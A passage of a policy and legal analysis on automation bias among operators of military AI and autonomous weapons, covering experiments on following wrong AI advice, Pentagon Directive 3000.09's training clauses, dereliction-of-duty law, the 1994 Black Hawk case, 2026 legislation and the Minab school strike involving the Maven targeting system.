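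### Cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong AI advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

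That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the public answered in 2022, three years before they did. The young public group also got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would give, while the cadets got 77%. The study is therefore partly comparing groups with different ability at the task. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five rounds give only a rough measure of that ability.

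After the researchers controlled for group membership, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. They tested only for a straight-line relationship, so they could have missed a curve like the earlier one. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that general lessons about AI protected the cadets.

The cadets seem to have been more discerning, not just more stubborn. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public hardly differentiated between the two. This is good evidence for telling operators exactly how a system has performed in tests, and it makes the Army's failure to tell Patriot crews about a known fault look worse.

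The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high because it seems to include trials where people had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch when the AI agreed. The number of trials matches all the easier rounds with AI advice.

Participants gave their own answer first and then chose whether to confirm or change it, so they could follow wrong advice only by switching. With an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, the machine's choice stands if the operator does nothing. Kahn and colleagues note that the experiment could not measure failures to act. The rate of uncorrected errors with such a system could therefore be well above 8%, even among equally good operators.

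Experiments on targeting decisions have produced conflicting results. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI decision-support system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limits. An experimental survey also can't reproduce the habits of an analyst who has already approved hundreds of sound recommendations.

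By contrast, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people who had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in unclear images often reversed their decisions when a robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Holbrook's participants trusted their own evidence less. They were unsure of what they had seen, so they had little basis for rejecting the robot's opinion.

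An Australian Army study shows that on-screen labels can fail to sway people who feel sure. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested 54 officer cadets and then another 27 with darker, blurred footage. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. A label identified the person correctly, incorrectly or not at all. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round.

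In some clips the person carried either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. When the footage was clear, the label was wrong and the person wore military clothing, the researchers' model estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision for the rifle but only 32% for the camera. The cadets therefore shot about two in three of the people carrying the camera in these conditions. With a correct label, the estimate for the camera rises to just 35%. The cadets remained very confident even when they were wrong.

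The labels were wrong as often as they were right, so ignoring them was sensible. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. But it is a useful warning that resisting the machine doesn't necessarily make someone a good supervisor.

An air-defence operator is probably closer to Holbrook's participants than to the Australian cadets. The operator usually can't see the aircraft, only a track that the weapon's own sensors produced.

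### Tests of possible remedies

Designers often propose that software should explain its advice. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information closed the gap between AI and human sources. This shows that explanations make people more willing to accept AI advice, but not that they help people spot bad advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations raised acceptance whether the AI was right or wrong. With explanations, teams were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

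A display can also reveal uncertainty by showing the alternatives the software considered. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people a model's two leading answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had got right. On the 76 it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been chance. A display that reads "missile, or possibly a descending aircraft" might still be worth having, but this experiment doesn't suggest that it alone would help operators catch many errors.

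Asking people for their own judgment first looks more promising. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, people interpreted X-rays before they saw the AI's opinion. Correct AI feedback then improved their accuracy by 13.4 points, while incorrect feedback reduced it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Dratsch's radiologists lost far more, between 37 and 60 points. The tasks and participants differed, so asking for people's judgment first may explain only part of the gap.

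The aircraft experiments also asked participants for their own judgment before showing them the advice, which may be one reason so few followed wrong advice. Most air-defence consoles show the machine's label at once. An operator with 13 seconds before a missile arrives has no time to classify the track independently, but someone reviewing targets from an AI decision-support system often has time, and it would be easy to ask for their judgment first.

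The case for planting software errors in training comes from a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite. It found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Trainees see too few software errors in ordinary practice. If software mislabels one track in 1,000, a trainee who sees 200 tracks has an 82% chance of seeing no errors.

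Instructors should therefore add errors, but only in a simulator, because a fake missile on a live console might lead someone to fire a real one. They also need to tell trainees how often the real system fails, or the trainees may lose trust in it as the Australian cadets did. *Measuring the Human Contribution* argues that examiners should score both how often people catch the AI's errors and how often they leave correct output alone, since a trainee scored only on catching errors could pass by rejecting everything.

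A second AI system is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* abandoned correct answers only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. People find agreement persuasive even when both systems share a fault, as the two Patriot radars probably did in 2003.

### What the Army and Navy taught

Operators learn from their organisation's default settings and manuals as well as from individual training. CSET found that, under Army guidance from 2002, Patriot crews were to fight in automatic mode by default. A crew that hears a lecture about questioning the software but then always works in automatic mode learns mainly from working in that mode.

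The Navy relied more on people, assigning several qualified sailors to identify each Aegis track. A 1991 training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be "functioning improperly", but it also told them that if time was short and the correct reply didn't come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The manual also called for their actions to become "almost second nature", which helps them act quickly but can make them less likely to stop and think.

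CSET concludes that neither approach removes the risk, and the record of both services supports that. The comparison can't show which style of training is safer, because ships and land batteries differ in many other ways and there have been few accidents. It does show that a court judging an operator's training should consider more than the course certificate, because the written default and the drills that crews repeated are at least as relevant.

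### When most people would have made the same mistake

The best-supported claims about training are fairly narrow. Skill at the underlying task makes people rely less on the machine, and at least some military trainees adjust their trust when they learn how well the machine has been tested. Reasonable evidence supports practising with planted errors and having people commit to a judgment before seeing the machine's answer. The evidence that a general course on AI produces good supervisors is weak. None of these experiments randomly assigned operators to take a course or go without one and then compared the two groups at a weapon console, which is the test an armed force would most need.

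Negligence usually depends on what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. What most people do is evidence of that, but it can't settle it, because a majority can be careless, just as most drivers on a road may be speeding. So the experiments are no excuse for someone who chose to look away, as the Uber operator in Tempe did, because watching the road didn't require her to resist a persuasive but wrong suggestion.

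The case is different for an operator who was watching the screen and accepted a plausible label. If most experienced operators would have accepted it too, a conviction would mainly punish the person who happened to be on duty and do little to deter the next operator, who is already trying to identify targets correctly.

The same evidence strengthens the case against the organisation, because it shows that the failure was foreseeable. If an armed force knows that six in ten crews accept a particular false label, it can hardly treat those crews as its main precaution against that error.

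Automation bias could become an excuse for every mistake. More than nine in ten decisions by West Point cadets withstood wrong advice, so a lapse in an equally easy task would be unusual and would need explaining. But careful people occasionally make unusual mistakes, and a court can't infer one operator's fault directly from a group's error rate. It also can't apply the error rate of radiologists or cadets to a missile crew.

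The incident itself would be a better source. Investigators could replay the recorded tracks in a simulator to other certified crews with the same training, display and time to decide as the operator, mixing in ordinary cases so that nobody knows which one went wrong. These crews should do somewhat better than the operator because they would not fear for their lives, so the operator has a strong defence if most of them still let the weapon fire. If most of them stop it, the court must still decide how much of the difference came from fear, fatigue or the hours of watching before the attack.

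## The Pentagon's rule on operator training

A military court will usually start from what the force told its people to do, though experiments can suggest what good training looks like. In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the armed services to train operators and certify that they have done so, but it does not set a level of skill that an operator must reach. After a mistaken attack, the lack of a skill standard can protect both the operator and the people who trained her and assigned her to the job from liability.

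### The clauses that concern operators

| Clause | Who must act | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2.a | The services that design the weapon | Allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" and make the controls readable to trained operators | Which level is appropriate |
| 1.2.b | Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon | Act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement | How much care is appropriate |
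| 2.9.b(7) | Heads of the military departments and some other defence bodies | Certify that operators have had training | The pass mark |
| 2.9.b(8) | The same officials | Review training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits | How often |
| 2.12.a | Combatant commanders, who run operations | Use weapons in a way that fits the operators' training | When a change of use needs new training |
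| 4.1.d | Three senior officials | Verify before fielding that training and displays allow proper human judgment | How much evidence is enough |
| 4.2 | The deputy defence secretary | May waive the senior officials' review in urgent need | What counts as urgent |

Paragraph 1.2.a has the most practical detail. It requires the display to show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself, and to give feedback on the system's status. Faults of both kinds occurred in the friendly-fire cases. According to Hawley, the Patriot director in 2003 did not realise that "ready" would make a launcher fire, and the Gettysburg's watch team did not know that the ship's IFF was down.

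The directive only requires the display to be "readily understandable to trained operators". The designer can therefore assume good training, while the instructor has to teach whatever display the designer delivers. If crews keep misreading the screen, the designer and the instructor can blame each other, and the directive doesn't settle which of them should have fixed the problem.

Paragraph 1.2.b applies most directly to the operator at the console. Its "appropriate care" standard is too vague to decide many cases, but the same sentence also requires the operator to follow safety rules and rules of engagement, which can be exact. If a battery's safety rules require the crew to leave automatic mode when IFF fails, an operator who stays in it has broken a specific rule. Without such a rule, a court would have to judge the operator by the "appropriate care" standard alone.

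Clause 2.9.b(7) requires certification that operators "have been trained in system capabilities, doctrine" and procedures so that they can use proper judgment and care. This requirement is weaker than it first appears, because an officer could truthfully certify an operator who attended the course but has never rejected a wrong label.

The next clause, 2.9.b(8), is stricter and requires operators and commanders to understand how the weapon's autonomy works and where it fails in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. If it had existed before 2003, the Army could hardly have complied while leaving a known Patriot software fault out of its courses. But the services only have to review the training "periodically", which could mean every year or every ten years.

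Under 2.12.a, commanders must use a weapon consistently with its testing, its certification and the training of its operators. This may be the most useful clause for investigators, because they can easily compare what a commander ordered with what the crew had practised. If a crew has trained only in semi-automatic mode and a commander orders automatic mode, the commander has a case to answer before anyone examines the crew's reactions. The same would apply to a commander who hurriedly introduced a new arrangement, as Patriot commanders did days before the F/A-18 shootdown.

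### Reviews that skip air defence

The checks in 4.1.d come closest to testing whether training works. Before the military fields a weapon, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that its displays, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment, so a list of completed courses should not be enough.

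But many air-defence weapons do not need these officials' review. Paragraph 1.2.d exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against missiles and other equipment arriving very quickly or in overwhelming numbers. This seems to cover the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis. The exemption depends on the intended use, so it applies even though such a weapon may mistake a friendly jet for a missile.

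It is reasonable to argue for exempting them because the armed forces have used these weapons for decades, and a crew under missile attack may have no alternative to automatic fire. But the weapons' record is also why someone outside the service should review the training. The Army or Navy still has to certify its own crews, but the directive does not require the three senior officials to check whether certified crews are adequately trained.

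The waiver in 4.2 covers only the senior review, so the services must still train and certify the operators of a weapon that they rush into combat. But the waiver removes the independent check on that training when the services have the least time to do it well.

Congress requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last, but it does not have to cover how the operators have prepared.

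### What the directive doesn't measure

The directive sets no minimum for training hours or test scores. It doesn't specify how much experience an operator needs before supervising a weapon alone, how quickly an operator must be able to notice a wrong target and stop the attack, or when a certificate expires.

The Pentagon's directive tells the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions and to develop certification for the staff who test the weapons. It does not require anyone to set a similar threshold for operators, who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

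This is odd, because the directive's definition of a weapon system's "failure" includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction". By that definition, the system can fail because an operator accepts a false label, and the services have a duty to make such failures less likely. Testing the software against a threshold while checking only that the operator has taken the course leaves the operator's performance unmeasured.

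The services can fill the gap with their own manuals, which already set drills and qualification standards for air-defence crews. But each service chooses how demanding its standards are, so an investigator may learn little from finding that a crew met them, just as Admiral Fogarty learned little when he judged the Vincennes crew adequately trained.

### From an internal rule to dereliction of duty

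Service members who fail to perform a duty under the directive can be prosecuted mainly under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for American service members, which covers dereliction of duty. The directive itself does not create a crime. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, a prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it. The failure must be wilful, negligent or due to "culpable inefficiency", meaning inefficiency without a reasonable excuse.

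The duty may come from a regulation, an order, a standard procedure or the custom of the service. Article 92 also makes it a separate offence to violate a general order or regulation, but under the manual, provisions that give only general guidelines may not support that charge. "Appropriate care" looks like such a provision. A prosecutor would do better to rely on a more specific rule from lower in the chain of command.

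Suppose an Army regulation makes battalion commanders responsible for certifying Patriot operators, and a battery's written procedure requires operators to leave automatic mode whenever the IFF alarm appears. An operator signs to confirm that she has read the procedure. Later, she ignores the alarm because she is talking to a colleague, and the battery shoots down a friendly jet. The procedure establishes her duty, her signature shows she knew of it, and the conversation is good evidence that she neglected it.

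Now suppose she was watching the screen and tried to follow the procedure, but confused the IFF alarm with a similar one because the course had shown her only a printed picture of it. Under the manual, she has a defence, because a failure that results from ineptitude is not dereliction. The manual's example is a recruit who tries earnestly throughout rifle training and still fails to qualify with the weapon.

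The rule makes sense because the threat of prison can deter carelessness but will not give anyone a skill they lack. It does not protect every operator who performs badly. An operator who had handled the same alarm correctly in twenty drills, or who had cheated on the qualifying test, would struggle to plead ineptitude. The Army can also still remove an incompetent operator from the console.

Poor training can help the defence in two other ways. If nobody taught the operator a procedure, it may be unreasonable to expect her to have known of the duty. Her lawyers can also argue that a careful person with the same training would have made the same mistake.

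This puts the force in an awkward position. To convict the operator, the prosecution needs to show that she was well prepared, and the certificate is some of its best evidence. The defence will then ask what the certificate was based on. If it was based on a short course with no practice at rejecting false labels, the next question is why an officer signed it.

Convicting that officer may be no easier. If he signed the certificate without looking at the records, he could himself be guilty of dereliction. If he knew it was false and meant to deceive, he could face the more serious charge of making a false official statement. But an officer who honestly applied a lax official standard has done what his service required. The directive places the duty to certify on the secretaries of the military departments, who are civilians and ordinarily outside military criminal law. Unless a service regulation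 assigns that duty to a named post, an investigator may find that the training programme was bad but that nobody in uniform had a legal duty to improve it.

Negligent dereliction of duty carries modest maximum penalties of three months' confinement, or 18 months if it causes death or grievous bodily harm.

### The 1994 Black Hawk court-martial

The closest American precedent concerns a man who supervised other people's use of weapons. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, where a coalition was enforcing a no-fly zone, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots received no reliable identification friend or foe (IFF) reply and, after flying past for a closer look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters.

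An American AWACS aircraft, which carries a large radar and a team of controllers, was watching the same airspace. Its crew had been in contact with the Black Hawks earlier and knew that friendly helicopters were in the area. About eight minutes passed between the lead pilot's first report of a radar contact and the shots, and in that time nobody on the AWACS warned the pilots that the contact might be friendly.

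Captain Jim Wang was the senior director on the AWACS, in charge of the controllers. The Air Force charged him with dereliction of duty for failing to control the airspace. It also charged one of the pilots and other AWACS crew members but dropped those charges before trial, so Wang was the only person court-martialed.

His position resembled that of an operator supervising an autonomous weapon, because he had not chosen the target and the case against him rested on what he and his team had failed to do while others prepared to fire. He had far more time than a Patriot crew, but he could stop the attack only by radioing pilots who had seen the helicopters themselves, and he depended on his controllers to tell him what was happening.

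The Air Force's own accident board found that the controllers did not accurately understand their responsibilities towards the helicopters. The mission crew commander, Wang's superior on the aircraft, had flown only one sortie in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. The board also found that people in the operation had not received consistent training on the rules of engagement. Wang's lawyers argued that he was taking the blame for failures across the whole operation.

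A panel of officers acquitted him in June 1995. Panels do not give reasons, so we can't know whether the officers accepted that poor training excused him. They may instead have doubted that he had the duty to protect the helicopters, because several people on the AWACS could have spoken up and each could plausibly have thought it was someone else's job. Both explanations fit Article 92, which requires the prosecution to prove that the accused himself had the duty and should have known it.

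That second possibility suggests a gap in the 2023 directive that training hours and test scores would not fill. A force can certify every member of a crew without deciding who must call off an attack. A written rule requiring the senior director to warn fighters about every friendly track nearby would have given Wang's prosecutors a much clearer case and might have led someone to warn the pilots.

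In August 1995, after the acquittal, the Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, barred several of the officers involved, including Wang, from flying duties for at least three years. An armed force can remove someone from a job without a conviction, even after an honest failure, and that may be a better response to ineptitude than a trial. But removing a few officers doesn't fix the training that the board had criticised.

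### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the 2023 directive and ordered a review every year after that. On 24 July, while the update was still pending, Just Security argued for tighter definitions rather than an overhaul. No new version was publicly known by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a text without releasing it.

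The 2023 directive therefore remains the best available guide to what American operators must learn. Any inquiry into an attack in the second half of 2026 will first have to establish which text was in force that day.

The memorandum contains little about training people to supervise weapons. Its instruction on the directive concerns the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. A separate clause orders a national-security AI curriculum within 120 days, which made it due by 3 October. The White House wants relevant staff to know how to use AI systems according to the rules and what current AI can and can't do.

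A general curriculum could help officials who buy software or write orders, but the evidence is less promising for weapon operators. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI relied most on AI advice, and no experiment has shown that general lessons teach people to catch a particular system's mistakes. An operator needs to know, for example, which flight paths the software confuses with a missile's, and a course on the state of AI is unlikely to include that.

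The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This supports supervision as a design goal but doesn't establish whether a given operator can supervise a system. The memorandum's section on accountability makes commanders answerable "at every level of command" for obligations on free speech, privacy and surveillance, but not for mistaken attacks.

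The yearly review could improve matters. The directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS, whose researchers want changes to definitions to carry through into doctrine and training. If a weapon's software changes every few months, a training rule left unreviewed for a decade will be out of date for most of that time. But the yearly review does not test crews, so unless the services also renew certificates when the software changes, an operator could hold a valid certificate for a version of the weapon that no longer exists.

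The main worry about the rewrite is its speed. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks. He asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. They covered protection against friendly fire, harm to civilians in countries that host American forces, enemy manipulation, briefings for allies, and the staff available to prevent and respond to civilian harm. In one, he asked whether adversaries might try to provoke incidents so that allies would restrict American access to their bases.

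None of the six questions was about operator training, although a serious answer to the first would have to include it. The point about provocation also applies to training, because operators who have practised only with broken equipment may not recognise a false track that an enemy has created on purpose. Clause 2.9.b(8) of the 2023 directive covers this, so shortening or dropping it in a new version would weaken the policy. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* adds that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders cannot easily tell how well the existing clauses work.

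### What Congress proposed

Congress could take some of these choices away from the Pentagon through the annual defence authorisation bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and give more content to "appropriate levels of human judgment". A covered system would have to

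- allow operators to supervise it, and to intervene or end an attack
- have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- give those in control adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

The committee also wanted a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could do more for training than the rest of the text, because instructors could turn near misses and recurring faults like the Gettysburg's into practice cases instead of waiting for an inquiry into a fatal accident.

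The records of target selection would also help courts by showing why the software chose a target. But the published summary of the draft does not mention records of the operator's training or of what the display showed, which an investigator would need to judge the operator's conduct.

The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, and the Arms Control Association reads it as largely endorsing the Pentagon's plans. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but how much such a ban would prohibit depends on how "appropriate" is defined.

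Much of the wording came from Democratic senators. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to keep human authority over lethal force. His own U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would require supervision and a means of ending an attack, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". These qualifiers weaken the duties, because a manufacturer could build a weapon too fast for anyone to supervise and then argue that its design made supervision inappropriate.

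A related U.S. Senate bill (2026) from Chris Coons of Delaware calls for "an appropriate understanding of the technology". The phrase already appears in the Pentagon's AI principles. Putting it into a statute would make it harder for a defence secretary to abandon, which is useful when the directive faces a rewrite every year. But it wouldn't give instructors a way to judge when a trainee understands enough.

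The phrase the committee adopted, "ultimate human responsibility", has a similar weakness. It ensures that somebody is responsible but doesn't identify the person. Several people on Wang's aircraft could have been that person, and the phrase would not have helped the court choose between them.

The draft gives much of the work of checking compliance to the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Testing a weapon with real crews is slow and expensive, so it is an obvious place to cut.

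The House version of the bill ordered the Pentagon to update its policies on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. That appears to leave the department more say over what the policies contain than the Senate version does. The department was already under a presidential order to update the directive.

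### The December bill

On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released a version of the bill that Smith (2026) calls final in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. The Senate released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two still differed. The Senate committee's text on supervision was therefore still a proposal at that point and did not legally bind operators.

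The December text's two titles on buying and testing weapons show where Congress found it easier to act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on standards for autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, a repository for test data and the deputy directors of the testing office. No section heading in those two titles refers to human judgment or to operators' supervision of weapons. A general rule on the use of force would normally sit in a later title, so these headings don't show whether negotiators kept or dropped the Senate's framework.

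Even the full Senate text would not fix the main omission, because it covers what the weapon must allow an operator to do and addresses only by implication whether the operator is able to do it.

### Should the Pentagon set numbers?

The Pentagon has good reasons to avoid a single set of numbers. The directive covers weapons ranging from guided missiles to drones that search for targets over a wide area. Forty hours of practice might be too much for one weapon and dangerously little for another. An enemy could also use a published response time to work out how fast an attack must be to defeat the crew.

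Numerical targets can also distort training. A response-time target, for example, might bring back the "rote drills" of the Patriot courses before 2003. If instructors reward crews for deciding within ten seconds, crews will learn to decide quickly even when waiting would be safer. A rigid limit would also be unfair in court if it treated a sensible delay as a breach of duty.

These are reasons not to use one number for every weapon or measure the wrong thing, but they don't justify having no measure at all. Without one, a service can call almost any course adequate, and a commander under pressure to deploy has no agreed minimum to cite when a crew isn't ready. A measurable standard would also be fairer to operators, who could learn before an accident what the force expects of them.

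The directive could require each service to set standards for each weapon and to have someone outside the training unit test crews against them. The tests could take place in a simulator session that resembles a real watch, with long quiet periods and ordinary traffic. Operators could be scored on how they respond to both planted errors and correct labels.

The test would need enough cases to limit the effect of luck. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and an operator catches only 70% of errors. With ten planted errors, she has about a 15% chance of passing by luck. With 40, the chance falls to about 0.3%. The longer test is also slightly fairer to a good operator who catches 95%, because her chance of passing rises from 91% to 95%. A certificate based on three or four memorable drills is weak evidence of how someone will perform on an ordinary night.

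Secrecy need not prevent this. The services could keep the figures classified and show them to Congress and investigators, much as the 2026 act lets the Pentagon put sensitive details of a waiver in a classified annex. A court-martial can also examine classified evidence in a closed session.

The standard should also include response time, as a limit on how the force may use the weapon and not as a target for the crew. Testers should measure how long well-trained operators need to check a doubtful track and compare that with the time they would have when using the weapon. If good crews need 25 seconds and have only 13 against a fast missile, more training may save a few seconds but is unlikely to close the gap. Officials who approve automatic fire in those conditions would then know in advance that they were relying on the software, and could not reasonably blame an operator for failing to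 make a check that their own tests had shown to be impossible.

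## The Minab school strike and rapid review of AI-produced targets

The Pentagon's directive was written for weapons and is a poor fit for software that only proposes targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile that was almost certainly American hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. That day US forces were using Maven, an AI decision-support system, to help choose targets. People approve the strikes that Maven proposes, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, and nobody had to stop a launch within seconds. The people who kept the target records, checked them or approved the attack could have caught the error, and some of them probably had much longer to do so than an air-defence crew has.

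### What officials and the UN have said

The school stood close to a naval complex of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The missile struck at about 10:45 on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and the UN's human rights chief cited 168, according to OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026). Later counts are lower. The Minab prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026).

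The US government has never formally accepted responsibility. On 7 March President Trump told reporters, without giving evidence, that the attack was "done by Iran". The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, striking next to the school, according to ProPublica. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

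The most detailed official finding comes from a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council. On 17 September, the mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had hit the school and a sports facility, and that both strikes were war crimes (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). Central Command denies the strike on the sports facility. The mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible" to verify that the school was a military target. The mission had asked American officials for information and received no reply.

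*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the advocacy site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's reasoning on the mental element. The mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the naval complex had gone astray, and concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building. It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and found recklessness. That finding doesn't mean anyone knew children were inside. The mission also used a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would, "reasonable grounds to believe", and had no access to the American target file.

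The Pentagon has been slow to release the findings of its own investigation. According to the Californian television station KEYT, a general from outside Central Command took over the investigation, and members of Congress say he submitted a first version in April, which Central Command then kept. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Cooper said on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described a new demand from Congress for the findings. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

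### Old data and a missed note

Almost everything known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* attributes a similar account to a US official and a second person briefed on the findings.

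The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the school had its own entrances by early 2016, so if the target record still treated the building as part of the naval complex, it was about ten years out of date. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that a scan of Iranian business listings also turned up the school, so the mistake could have been found without gathering new intelligence.

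Someone in the US government may already have identified the site as a school. The technology news site The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, says the military missed a note containing that information. It links the failure to intelligence databases that did not share data and to a delayed move from an old system to a new one. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both, did not directly address these flaws and pointed to its analysts' thorough work.

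O'Connor instead summarises the press reports as describing "ignored warnings". The difference between a missed note and an ignored warning could decide a criminal case. An officer who read the note and went ahead knew of a specific danger. If the note was in a database that the officer couldn't search, the officer had received no warning, and the fault lies with whoever left the two systems unconnected. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell which happened.

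### Maven's part in the attack

Maven, built by the US company Palantir, combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data on one screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports, based on senior officials' statements, that the Pentagon used it in the Iran campaign to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in the first month. The Pentagon has since adopted the software widely, with more than 100,000 personnel using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

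None of this establishes what Maven did with the school. Semafor's sources blamed people for the error, and its article says the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The naval complex at Minab was a fixed site that American intelligence had known about for years. People may therefore have created the mistaken record long before the war, and Maven may only have passed it on.

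Maven's accuracy at recognising objects is probably irrelevant for the same reason. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, and even perfect recognition might not have helped, because software can correctly recognise a building in a photograph and still attach it to a record that gives the wrong use.

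Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven was reportedly running Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). In October, Palantir's technology chief said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026).

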